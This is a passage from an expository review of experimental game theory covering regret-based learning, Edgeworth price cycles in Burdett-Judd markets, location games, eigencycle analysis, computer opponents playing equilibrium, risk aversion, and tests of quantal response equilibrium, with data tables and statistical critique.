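Reaction to the last round is a much stronger rival. From any paying combination, two players who always choose the best response to the other's last choice follow the six-move cycle of Shapley's game. They reproduce the correlated equilibrium exactly, with no memory beyond one round. (If they start on an unpaid combination, however, both move at once and land on another unpaid one, so they need an occasional mistake to escape.)

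Players with low information couldn't work out best responses directly, but an even simpler rule would do. Suppose a player repeats a choice that earned 200, switches at random after earning nothing, and repeats a choice that earned 100 with probability *s*, otherwise switching at random. If both players follow this rule, the long-run share of rounds that pay nothing is

(1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*).

This share equals the Nash value of one third when *s* is 1/2, and falls to 21% when *s* is 0.73 and 15% when *s* is 0.82. That span covers nearly the whole range in the experiment, so the joint frequencies can't show that players learned from regret over many rounds.

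The effect of the bars is better evidence for regret. A player who reacts only to the last payoff would ignore them, but average payoffs were closer to 150 each with counterfactual bars than with average bars (*p* = 0.001 with low information and 0.018 with high information, though the second comparison uses only four sessions). The more players regretted not choosing an alternative, the more likely they were to switch to it.

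Players did not follow Hart and Mas-Colell's rule exactly. Under that rule, how much worse an alternative would have done does not matter, but most players responded to this difference. They were also less consistent than the regret models that Friedman and colleagues fitted to their choices. In simulations of one such model with counterfactual bars and low information, about 3% of rounds paid nothing, compared with 15% in the experiment.

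Every treatment displayed one kind of bar or the other, so the experiment is evidence that people respond to regret when a computer calculates it for them. They may not track it on their own.

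## Price-setting and location games

Sellers who compete on price can end up in a cycle like the one in the Mod Game, where players chase one another round a circle of numbers. Each seller gains by charging slightly less than the others, until prices are so low that a seller does better by jumping back to a high price and selling to fewer buyers. Then the undercutting starts again. Economists call these Edgeworth cycles, after Francis Edgeworth, who described the pattern.

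### Why the equilibrium is a distribution of prices

Kenneth Burdett and Kenneth Judd's 1983 model explains why sellers of identical goods might charge different prices. One version used in experiments has six sellers and 100 buyers per seller. Buyers will pay up to $1.80, and production costs nothing. Two-thirds of buyers see only one seller's price, while the others see two and choose the lower. Each seller therefore has about 67 buyers who see no other price, and about 67 who also see a rival's.

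If everyone charges $1.80, each seller gets 100 buyers and earns 180. A seller who cuts the price to $1.79 wins every comparison, gets 133 buyers and earns about 239. The others have the same incentive, so the price keeps falling. Once it reaches 90 cents, undercutting earns slightly less than 120, while a seller who goes back to $1.80 keeps the 67 buyers who see no other price and earns 120. The best response therefore jumps from the bottom of the range to the top.

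No single price can be an equilibrium, so sellers have to mix over a whole range of prices. Write *F*(*p*) for the probability that a rival charges less than *p*. A seller who charges *p* then gets 66⅔ × (2 − *F*(*p*)) buyers on average. Every price in the range has to earn the same 120 as the highest price does, so

66⅔ × *p* × (2 − *F*(*p*)) = 120, which gives *F*(*p*) = 2 − 1.8/*p*.

Prices run from $0.90 to $1.80. Half of them are below $1.20, and a quarter are above $1.44.

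### Stable and unstable markets

Cason and Friedman tested this model in 2003, in discrete rounds in which all sellers set prices simultaneously. Average prices were close to the equilibrium. Cason, Friedman and Wagener (2005), in *The dynamics of price dispersion, or Edgeworth variations*, reanalyzed the data and found hints of cycles. For example, small price changes were more often downward than upward. But a typical run had 30 rounds, enough for only one or two complete cycles, and the experiment included no market with a stable mixed equilibrium for comparison.

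Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2021) addressed both problems in *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles*. They let sellers change prices at any moment and compared the market described above, whose equilibrium is unstable, with one whose equilibrium is stable. In the stable market, 80% of buyers see one price, 10% see two and 10% see three. Its equilibrium prices run from $1.11 to $1.80, with a median of $1.48.

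The difference in stability comes from how sales rise as a seller moves down the price ranking. In the unstable market, the most expensive seller gets 67 buyers, a seller in the middle gets 100 and the cheapest gets 133. Moving from the top to the middle raises sales by 50%, and moving from the middle to the bottom raises them by 33%. In the stable market, the numbers are 80, 97.5 and 130, so the gains are 22% and 33%. Ed Hopkins and Robert Seymour proved in 2002 that the equilibrium is stable under a wide class of learning rules if the percentage gain keeps growing down the ranking, and unstable if it keeps shrinking. Similarly, Rock-Paper-Scissors is stable when a win is much better than a tie.

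The experiment had 39 markets at Purdue University, nearly all with six sellers who stayed together for the whole session. The sellers were students in 30 markets and business professionals on part-time MBA courses in the other nine. More than two-fifths of the professionals had set prices in their jobs. A computer played the buyers. Most trading periods lasted 90 seconds. Sellers chose prices with a slider, and the price followed the slider almost at once, at medium speed or slowly, depending on the treatment.

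In 23 markets, sellers saw their rivals' prices and a line showing what they would currently earn at every possible price. In another eight, they saw only their rivals' prices, and in the last eight they saw neither. The student sessions with full information also included some periods played in discrete rounds, but the published results cover only the continuous-time periods.

### Observed prices

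The table gives the range of averages across the three adjustment speeds. Spread is the interquartile range of price, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

| | Median price, equilibrium | Median price, observed | Spread, equilibrium | Spread, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, full information | $1.48 | $1.47–1.50 | $0.37 | $0.40–0.45 |
| Stable, limited information | $1.48 | $1.53–1.55 | $0.37 | $0.39–0.43 |
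| Unstable, full information | $1.20 | $1.32–1.34 | $0.41 | $0.38–0.41 |
| Unstable, limited information | $1.20 | $1.36–1.39 | $0.41 | $0.40–0.45 |

In the stable market with full information, median prices were within two cents of the equilibrium and not significantly different from it. The match was worse at the top of the range, where sellers charged exactly $1.80 about 9% of the time. In the unstable market, median prices were 12 to 19 cents above equilibrium, and all of these differences were significant at the 1% level. Equilibrium correctly predicts a lower median in the unstable market, but the observed gap between the markets was about 16 cents, compared with a predicted 28.

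High prices helped the sellers as a group. Equilibrium profits are 144 in the stable market and 120 in the unstable one. More than three-quarters of sellers earned more than the average of the two, 132, over the whole session. Individual sellers could still have done a little better by choosing more carefully. In the unstable market, a seller charging the observed median price of about $1.32 would get 100 buyers on average and earn 132, 10% more than a seller charging $1.80.

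The experiment doesn't establish that cycles caused the high prices in the unstable market. Cason and colleagues did not calculate a TASP (the average over one lap of the cycle) for prices, so they could not directly compare its fit with that of the equilibrium. In their simulation of noisy best responses, the median and spread follow a loop around the equilibrium, and it isn't obvious that an average over this loop would be 12 cents higher.

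Random choice within the equilibrium price range fits the medians surprisingly well. Sellers have no reason to charge less than this range, because $1.80 earns more whatever their rivals do. If they chose every price in the range with equal probability, the median would be about $1.45 in the stable market and $1.35 in the unstable one. With full information, the observed medians are within five cents of these values. Random choice fits the spreads less well, because it predicts a spread ten cents wider in the unstable market, whereas the two markets had similar spreads. Still, the close match between equilibrium and observed medians in the stable market is weaker evidence of equilibrium play than it appears, because random choice would have produced almost the same median.

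### Price cycles

To look for cycles, Cason and colleagues plotted each market's median price on the horizontal axis and the spread of its prices on the vertical axis. When prices are high and sellers start to undercut each other, the median and the spread both fall. Then a few sellers jump to a high price, so the spread grows. As others follow them, the median rises until undercutting resumes. This sequence runs clockwise on the plot. The researchers counted how often each market crossed a line below the centre of its path and calculated the same rotation index as in their Rock-Paper-Scissors experiment.

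| | Rotation index | Size of cycle at the line |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, full information | 0.58–0.59 | $0.09–0.10 |
| Stable, limited information | 0.39–0.48 | $0.08–0.09 |
| Unstable, full information | 0.64–0.66 | $0.12–0.15 |
| Unstable, limited information | 0.46–0.66 | $0.11–0.13 |

The index was significantly positive in all 12 combinations of market, information and speed. In the unstable market with full information and fast adjustment, groups crossed the line clockwise 8.3 times a period and counterclockwise 2.0 times. The cycles did not fade between the first and second halves of a period, even in the stable market. Markets with professional sellers had less regular cycles than markets with students, but cycle size and median prices did not differ significantly.

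These cycles were noisy because individual sellers often changed their prices in the wrong direction. When the best response was above a seller's current price, 61% of price changes were upward, and when it was below, 58% were downward. Sellers were also more likely to leave a price unchanged when the best response was below it than when it was above. Cason and colleagues point out that a small cut reduces profit unless it takes the price below a rival's, so sellers who tried only small changes would have been discouraged from cutting.

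Cycles were between 17% and 67% larger in the unstable market. Cason and colleagues take this as support for the theory of unstable learning, but chance would also produce a difference. Cycle size in the table is how far the spread was below its average when a group crossed the line. Six sellers who drew their prices independently from the equilibrium distribution would sometimes have prices close together. By a rough calculation, the standard deviation of their spread would be about 11 cents in the stable market and 15 cents in the unstable one. The measured cycles could therefore shrink to nothing, as the theory predicts for the stable market, only with far more than six sellers. The direction of rotation is better evidence that sellers responded to one another, since independent draws have no preferred direction. The index was also slightly but significantly higher in the unstable market,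 by 0.08 on average.

### Location games that cycle in opposite directions

Sellers in these markets might gradually lower their prices out of habit, because people associate competition with price cuts. A game in which payoffs can reverse the direction of the cycle can test this explanation. *Cyclical behavior in large location games* (Gary Charness, Daniel Friedman, Weinan Gong and Lones Smith, 2026) reports such an experiment. Players choose a point on a line in continuous time, and their payoffs depend on their own location and on how many players are at lower locations. In equilibrium, players spread over a range of locations, as sellers do over prices. The four treatments set a parameter, γ, to 2, 3.6, 4.4 or 6.

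In *Eigenmanifold in Game*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) divided the line into eight intervals, numbered from low to high, and reanalysed the data. With γ = 2, players behaved much like the sellers. They mostly moved down in small steps, from interval 3 to 2 to 1, and occasionally made a large jump up, for example from 1 to 4. With γ = 6, they mostly moved up in small steps, from 6 to 7 to 8, and then dropped back towards the middle. The busiest part of the line also shifted from the lower intervals to the upper ones.

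As in the mirrored Rock-Paper-Scissors game, the reversal is strong evidence that players were following the payoffs.

### Eigencycles

With many possible prices or locations, a group's mix of choices can move in many directions at once, and the median and spread capture only part of this movement. Wang and Yao developed a more detailed method in their 2020 re-analysis of the data from O'Neill's card game. For every pair of strategies, it compares the rotation that a learning model implies with the rotation in the data. Zhijian Wang's group at Zhejiang University has since applied the method to other experiments.

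The first step is to linearise the learning equations at the equilibrium, which means replacing them with simpler equations that are accurate for small departures. Take Rock-Paper-Scissors with payoffs of 2 for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Let *r*, *p* and *s* be the amounts by which the shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors exceed one third. Under the replicator dynamic, small departures change at the rates

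d*r*/d*t* = (*s* − *p*)/3, d*p*/d*t* = (*r* − *s*)/3, d*s*/d*t* = (*p* − *r*)/3.

Rock's share grows, for instance, when Scissors is more common than Paper. These equations have a solution in which all three shares rise and fall by the same amount. Paper peaks a third of a cycle after Rock, and Scissors peaks a third of a cycle after Paper.

A complex eigenvector summarises this motion by giving each strategy a size, for how far its share swings, and an angle, for when it peaks. Here the sizes are all 1, and the angles are 0°, −120° and −240°. For any two strategies *m* and *n*, the eigencycle is

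π × (size of *m*) × (size of *n*) × sin(angle of *m* − angle of *n*).

This is the area of the ellipse that the two shares trace when plotted against each other, with a sign showing the direction. It is π × sin 120°, or 2.72, for Rock and Paper, Paper and Scissors, and Scissors and Rock, so the model implies equal rotation in all three pairs, in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors.

The second step is to measure rotation in the data with angular momentum, which Wang had earlier used on the games with Dumb. If *m* and *n* are now the two shares in one round, and *m*′ and *n*′ the shares in the next, the measure for that round is

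*m* × *n*′ − *n* × *m*′.

Suppose half of a group plays Rock in the first round, half plays Paper in the second and half plays Scissors in the third, with the remaining players split evenly between the other two actions in each round. The group then returns to its starting mix. For Rock and Paper, the three changes in the mix give 0.1875, −0.0625 and −0.0625, an average of about 0.021. The other two pairs have the same average, as the eigencycles imply.

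With three strategies, however, this agreement is automatic. The shares add up to one, so over complete laps all three pairs must have the same rotation, and only its direction is left to test. The method is more informative with four or more strategies. In O'Neill's game, each of the two players has four cards, which gives eight shares and 28 pairs. Working through the linearised equations for that game gives a cycle in the players' use of the Joker, and cycles among the number cards that turn half as fast. Wang and colleagues count O'Neill's experiment, along with 16 other discrete settings, as support for their method. Such cycles cannot be seen in O'Neill's averages, which were close to equilibrium.

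The calculation also does not show whether cycles grow or shrink. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the eigenvector and eigencycles stay the same if the payoff for a win is 1.1 or 4 instead of 2, although one of these games is unstable and the other is stable. The speed of a cycle needs a separate calculation. *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2×2 games* (2012) compared predicted and observed speeds in twelve games with two choices per player and found that cycles were faster where theory predicted they would be.

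### Six price and location treatments

Wang and colleagues (2026) were the first to test eigencycles in games where players choose a number. They used six treatments: Charness and colleagues' four location games, and the discrete rounds of the stable and unstable price markets that Cason and colleagues had left out of their published results. They divided each range of prices or locations into 10 to 100 intervals, linearised the replicator dynamic, and fitted the measured rotation as a weighted sum of the patterns that the eigenvectors imply. In the main pattern, a single wave of players travels along the range. The other patterns have two waves, three, and so on.

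| | Variation explained, 10 intervals | Variation explained, 100 intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable price market | 42% | 21% |
| Stable price market | 89% | 31% |
| Location game, γ = 2 | 36% | 30% |
| Location game, γ = 3.6 | 30% | 15% |
| Location game, γ = 4.4 | 61% | 6% |
| Location game, γ = 6 | 83% | 50% |

The fit was statistically significant in all 60 combinations of treatment and number of intervals, and so was the main pattern on its own. These tests overstate the strength of the evidence because they treat each pair of intervals as a separate observation. Going from 10 to 100 intervals raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950, but they all come from the same choices by the same people. The *p*-values therefore become extremely small as the grid gets finer, even though the model explains less of the variation. With γ = 4.4 and 100 intervals, the *p*-value for the main pattern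 is about 2 in 100 billion, but the pattern explains only about 1% of the variation in rotation. A fairer test would treat each group of players as one observation.

Two other results are more convincing. First, the main pattern, with no weights fitted to the data, correctly predicts that players will drift down and jump up when γ is 2 and do the reverse when γ is 6. It also predicts which end of the line will be busier. Second, in an idealised version of the model, the two-wave pattern should have half the weight of the main one and the three-wave pattern a third, provided random shocks are equally strong for every pattern. With 100 intervals, the observed ratios were roughly the right size, between 0.37 and 0.67 for two waves and between 0.10 and 0.44 for three.

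Linearised equations are accurate only near the equilibrium, and groups in these experiments often strayed far from it. Wang and colleagues reply that the method has worked in earlier experiments where this also happened, such as those of Binmore and colleagues. That reasonably supports using it to find the direction of a cycle, but a significant fit doesn't show how large the approximation error is. In the price markets, the model explained less of the rotation in the unstable market than in the stable one at every number of intervals. Larger departures from equilibrium could be the reason, though two markets are too few to tell.

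The method also cannot explain why average prices differ from the equilibrium. It assumes that prices cycle around the equilibrium, but the median price in the unstable continuous-time market was at least 12 cents higher. It doesn't predict the size of the cycles either. Cycles in a linear model grow forever, shrink to nothing or keep their initial size, so something outside the model must determine how large they become.

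## How experiments separate the explanations

The high prices in the unstable market could reflect cycles, noisy choices or near-random pricing. Many departures from equilibrium are similarly ambiguous, because opponents, preferences and chance all affect the same frequencies. To tell the causes apart, experimenters have replaced human opponents with computers, chosen payments that limit the effect of attitudes to risk, and tested models on the order of choices as well as on averages.

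### A computer that plays the equilibrium

When two people depart from equilibrium, each may be responding sensibly to the other's mistakes. Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011), in *Man versus Nash*, ruled this out by replacing the human opponent with a computer that chose at random with the equilibrium probabilities. Sixty students each played one of two games for 200 rounds, with tokens worth ten cents. They played in pairs for the first 23 rounds, and then the experimenters switched every student to the computer without telling them.

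In Pursue-Evade, Column pays Row one token if both choose Left and two tokens if both choose Right. In equilibrium, both play Left two-thirds of the time. In Gamble-Safe, Right earns one token for certain, while Left earns two tokens or nothing, depending on the opponent's choice. In equilibrium, both play Left half the time. The table covers the last 100 rounds.

| | Left, equilibrium | Left, average | Left, range across students | Students significantly off equilibrium |
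|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue-Evade, Row | 67% | 59% | 43–72% | 6 of 15 |
| Pursue-Evade, Column | 67% | 41% | 1–80% | 14 of 15 |
| Gamble-Safe, Row | 50% | 46% | 15–76% | 11 of 15 |
| Gamble-Safe, Column | 50% | 28% | 0–52% | 10 of 15 |

These departures cost the students nothing on average. In Pursue-Evade, for example, Row earned an average of 2/3 from either Left (2/3 × 1) or Right (1/3 × 2). In an equilibrium without mixing, a player who departs usually loses money at once, but here the computer never exploited a departure.

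The students faced opponents who played the equilibrium mix, so any mix they chose was a best response, and they were not making mistakes in the usual sense. Nor can their departure from equilibrium be explained by opponents who failed to converge. The experiment contradicts the stronger claim that a mixed equilibrium is self-enforcing, meaning that people who face equilibrium play will settle on their own part of it.

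A student who plays Left half the time may be mixing evenly every round, or playing Left for ten rounds and then Right for ten. To distinguish these cases, Shachat and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model, in which a student is in one of a few unobserved states, such as "always Left" or "even mix", and moves between them with fixed probabilities. The researchers estimated those probabilities from the sequence of choices and calculated how much time students would spend in each state in the long run.

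| | Always Left | Always Right | Even mix | Equilibrium mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue-Evade, Row | 15% | 13% | 41% | 32% |
| Pursue-Evade, Column | 13% | 23% | 54% | 10% |
| Gamble-Safe, Row | 2% | 8% | 90% | same as even mix |
| Gamble-Safe, Column | 7% | 41% | 53% | same as even mix |

Under the model, Row players in Pursue-Evade spend more than a quarter of their time making fixed choices, and Column players more than a third. Column players who started playing only Right continued for 13 rounds on average. Shachat and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium is self-enforcing only where it coincides with the even mix. But if people tend to mix evenly in any game, their play in Gamble-Safe may match the equilibrium largely by coincidence.

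The 90% figure for Row in Gamble-Safe also needs caution. The model had only one mixed state for that game, so it had to classify anyone who mixed as either playing the even mix or alternating between fixed choices. Five of the 15 Row students played Left between 61% and 76% of the time, which is significantly more than half. The figure is also an extrapolation, because in the model students leave the even mix about once in 500 rounds, and the actual students played the computer for only 177.

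In Gamble-Safe, Column players who appear to alternate between fixed choices may sometimes be mixing but rarely choosing Left. When the researchers estimated each state's probability of Left instead of fixing it in advance, the estimate for one state was between 3% and 8%. The evidence for fixed choices is stronger in Pursue-Evade, where the estimated states were close to the assumed ones.

### What the payoffs are worth to the players

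Against the computer, both roles in Gamble-Safe have the same choice between one token for certain and an even chance of two tokens or nothing. A risk-averse student would prefer the certain token. Risk aversion could therefore explain why Column gambled only 28% of the time, but not why Row gambled much more often.

Risk aversion also changes the equilibrium. Suppose *x* tokens are worth *x*^(1 − *r*) to a player, where *r* is 0 for a risk-neutral player and higher for a more cautious one. With *r* = 0.43, two tokens are worth only 1.48 times as much as one. In an equilibrium between two such players, Row would gamble 33% of the time and Column 67%. The computer's even mix is therefore the equilibrium mix only if students are risk-neutral.

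Attitudes to risk don't matter in a single round of a game with two outcomes, such as O'Neill's. *On the Irrelevance of Risk Attitudes in Repeated Two-Outcome Games* (Wooders and Shachat, 2001) shows that they don't matter over many rounds either, even if a player values the tenth win more than the fiftieth. The proof assumes that the two players have directly opposed interests and that their preferences satisfy a monotonicity condition (roughly, that more wins are better than fewer).

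In the last round, a player gains either one win or nothing, whatever the score, so both players just want the best chance of winning it. They play it like a single game, and each player's chance of winning it doesn't depend on the score. A win in the round before therefore leaves a player one win better off, and the same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first. It would fail for someone who only wanted to reach a target score.

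Rock-Paper-Scissors has ties as well as wins and losses, so the theorem doesn't cover it. If a loss pays nothing and *r* = 0.43, a win would have to pay about 3.4 times as much as a tie, rather than twice, for the equilibrium to be stable. The San Diego groups showed little sign of this higher threshold, since they stayed close to equal shares at a win payoff of 2.

Paying subjects in lottery tickets, as Ochs did, is meant to make them risk-neutral in any game. If each ticket adds one percentage point to the chance of a fixed prize, then 40 tickets are worth four times as much as 10, however the subject values money. But Goeree and colleagues found that a model combining quantal response equilibrium with risk aversion fitted Ochs's data best at *r* = 0.42, close to the 0.43 estimated for the Caltech games, which paid in money. They infer that the tickets did not make subjects risk-neutral.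 Alternatively, *r* may partly measure something else, such as a general tendency to respond too little to large payoffs.

Goeree and colleagues designed a game in which risk aversion and noise have different effects. Payoffs are in cents, with Row's first.

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Up** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Row: Down** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

Up and Left are the safe choices. In equilibrium, risk-neutral players choose Up 53% of the time as Row and Right 53% of the time as Column. Noise alone can't push Column's frequency of Right below half, as long as the errors favour neither strategy. If Column played Right less than half the time, Down would pay Row more, so Row would mostly play Down. Right would then pay Column more, so Column would mostly play Right, which contradicts the assumption.

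Six groups of 10 to 12 people played this game for ten rounds with random partners. They chose Up 47% of the time and Right 35%. Left was more common than Right in all six groups. If each were equally likely to be the more common choice in a group, all six groups would favor the same one only one time in 32. Noise without risk aversion therefore doesn't explain the result.

Risk aversion without noise doesn't fit the data either. With *r* = 0.43, the equilibrium would have about 38% Up and 38% Right. The model that combines risk aversion with noise matches both observed shares almost exactly, but this is weak evidence because the model has two adjustable parameters and only two shares to match. Better evidence is that the estimate of *r* in this game, 0.44, is close to the estimates from the other games. The same people also chose between safe and risky lotteries with the same four payoffs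 and no opponent, and those choices gave an *r* of 0.31. Risk aversion is probably part of the explanation, but its strength is uncertain.

### Two points from equilibrium

Goeree and colleagues counted each group as one observation because people in a group respond to one another. If one player happens to start with a run of Lefts, their partners may adjust, and then so may the partners' later opponents, which means that one chance run can affect hundreds of choices. Habits also link the choices of a single person. In *Man versus Nash*, about 25 of the 60 students departed significantly from serial independence, and nearly all of them repeated their choices too often.

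Suppose ten groups play ordinary matching pennies and the Row players in each group make 1,000 choices. The groups' shares of Heads are 46%, 48%, 49%, 50%, 51%, 53%, 54%, 55%, 56% and 58%. The average is 52%, two percentage points above the equilibrium share of 50%.

| | 10,000 independent choices | Ten independent groups |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from equilibrium | 2 points | 2 points |
| Standard error | 0.5 points | 1.2 points |
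| Departure in standard errors | 4.0 | 1.65 |
| *p*-value | 0.00006 | 0.13 |

The first calculation strongly rejects equilibrium, while the second does not. The second is the right one here because the groups differ far more than they would if all choices were independent. Their shares have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, compared with the 1.6 expected by chance. For estimating the average, these 10,000 choices contain about as much information as 1,700 independent ones.

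If all ten groups had been between 51% and 53%, with the same average, both calculations would reject equilibrium, but the departure would still be small. An opponent who exploited it by always playing Tails would win 52 rounds in 100 instead of 50. With a million independent choices, even a share of 50.1% would be two standard deviations from equilibrium, so a large enough experiment will reject any prediction that isn't exactly right.

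Row players in Gamble-Safe averaged 46.3% Left, 3.7 points below equilibrium. Shachat and colleagues treated the players' 1,500 choices as independent and got a *p*-value below 0.01. But each student faced the computer separately, so it makes more sense to count each student once. The standard error then rises from 1.3 points to 4.9, which makes the departure less than one standard error. The Column players' average of 28% is still about five standard errors below equilibrium when each student counts once.

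The Row players' average is close to equilibrium mainly because large individual departures cancel out. Counting each student once therefore removes the evidence that Row players depart from equilibrium on average, but strong evidence remains that most do individually.

### Can any data contradict quantal response equilibrium?

A different weakness of explanations based on errors is that they may fit too many possible results. In quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players in effect add a random error to each strategy's expected payoff and choose the strategy with the highest total. The logit version assumes a particular distribution of errors, but the general definition only requires the errors to have the same average, which can be set to zero.

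Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that this general version of quantal response equilibrium can fit any frequencies in any single game, as long as players use every strategy at least occasionally. Suppose Heads earns a player 1 less than Tails, but the player chooses Heads 90% of the time. Suppose also that the error on Heads is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, and that Tails has no error. The error averages zero, since 0.9 × 2 = 0.1 × 18, but it makes Heads look better than Tails 90% of the time, so the model fits the player's choices exactly even though Heads earns less.

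A suitable distribution exists for every player and any number of strategies, even if the errors on different strategies must be independent. One also exists if the errors must all have the same distribution, provided they can be correlated.

A successful test of QRE can still be informative, because data can contradict the logit version. In the 9-to-1 game, that version allows only a single curve of possible frequencies. But how much it rules out depends on the game. In one three-strategy game that McKelvey and Palfrey analysed, it allows almost any split between two of the strategies, as long as the equilibrium strategy is at least as common as the other. Haile and colleagues recommend working out the range of possible predictions before treating a good fit as evidence.

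In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) replied by restricting how players respond to payoffs. Players must choose strategies with higher expected payoffs more often, which rules out the example above. If one strategy's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, players must also choose that strategy more often. Data can violate these conditions. For example, if players are risk neutral, average play in game 7 of the Bonn experiment violates the first.

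Haile and colleagues propose testing QRE across several games while assuming that the distribution of errors stays the same. Under this assumption, QRE predicts, for example, that players will choose Heads at least as often as before if a change in payoffs makes Heads more attractive relative to Tails. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019) ran such a test with a series of matching pennies games in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*. They rejected QRE in the pooled data, but when they tested subjects individually, they could not reject the hypothesis that over half responded to payoffs as QRE assumes.

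*Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie, 2024) estimates both the distribution of errors and the value players place on money from the data. A hundred participants in Vienna each played 200 matching pennies games. One winning payoff for each player varied from game to game between 10 and 48, while the other payoffs stayed at 8 or 16.

With 10,000 choices in each role, the pooled data rejected QRE under every set of assumptions (*p* < 0.0001). However, the versions with flexible errors achieved more than 90% of the improvement over random choice that came from fitting a flexible curve directly to the choices, which gave the best possible score. QRE is detectably wrong here but still a good approximation, and as Hoelzemann and colleagues point out, the rejection doesn't contradict the good fit.

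They also tested whether each participant responded to the opponents' actual frequencies, as QRE requires. The test rejected this for 70% of participants when it assumed logit errors and risk neutrality, and for 30% when it allowed a flexible error distribution and a flexible value of money. A more flexible model is harder to reject, but in simulations with 200 choices per player, the test detected at least 94% of players who reasoned one step less than their opponents, so it can detect some large departures. The 30% rejection rate is also well above the 5% expected by chance, although the test rejects somewhat too often in samples of this size.

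The estimated errors did not average zero. Participants behaved as if the option at the top of the screen were worth about €3 more than it was. Most applications of QRE assume that no such bias exists. If an experiment uses only one layout, a researcher could easily mistake this bias for a response to payoffs.

### Averages, sequences and motion

Several learning models can also produce the same average choice frequencies. In *Learning in experimental games*, Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012) therefore tested four models on both averages and individual choices, using the twelve games with two choices per player. They compared each model's simulated averages with the observed ones and measured how well it predicted individual choices round by round.

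Two of the models, action-sampling learning and impulse-matching learning, turn the ideas behind action-sampling equilibrium and impulse balance into learning rules. Both reproduced the averages. But self-tuning experience-weighted attraction, a version of the model that Cason and colleagues fitted to the games with Dumb, best predicted individual choices, and impulse-matching learning came second. The fourth model was reinforcement learning.

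Chmura and colleagues also compared the learning models with a benchmark that predicts the overall frequencies in every round. If Column plays Left 69% of the time, the benchmark gives Left a probability of 69% in each round, whatever has just happened. Only self-tuning experience-weighted attraction and impulse-matching did better than this. Action-sampling learning had roughly the right averages, but its round-to-round adjustments did not improve on a fixed prediction. A good fit to averages is therefore weak evidence that people learn in the way a model assumes.

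Wang and colleagues compared the 15 models against a third standard, the pattern of motion in the continuous-time Rock-Paper-Scissors games. All 15 predict counterclockwise cycles, so direction can't separate them, but they differ in where they predict fast movement. The table gives *R*² for five of the models, separately for speed and for turning (measured by angular momentum). A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and a negative value means the model does worse than predicting the same motion everywhere.

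| | Unstable game, turning | Unstable game, speed | Stable game, turning | Stable game, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection dynamics | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Noisy best response, λ = 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Exact best response | 0.66 | −0.18 | 0.25 | −2.31 |
| Replicator dynamics | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.01 |

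Projection dynamics was the best model overall, but in the stable game it did worse than Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, in which people move towards strategies that earn more than the group average. The overall difference between the two models was not significant. The tests also make differences look more significant than they are, because Wang and colleagues analysed the same two games on three different grids and counted the results as separate observations. Replicator dynamics more clearly fit poorly, explaining less than a tenth of the variation on every measure.

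Even projection dynamics wrongly predicts that groups in the unstable game will spiral out to the edge of the triangle. The students' cycles stayed smaller than the Shapley triangle. Wang and colleagues fitted the average motion at each point and left out the random movements around it, which may have helped keep the groups away from the edge.
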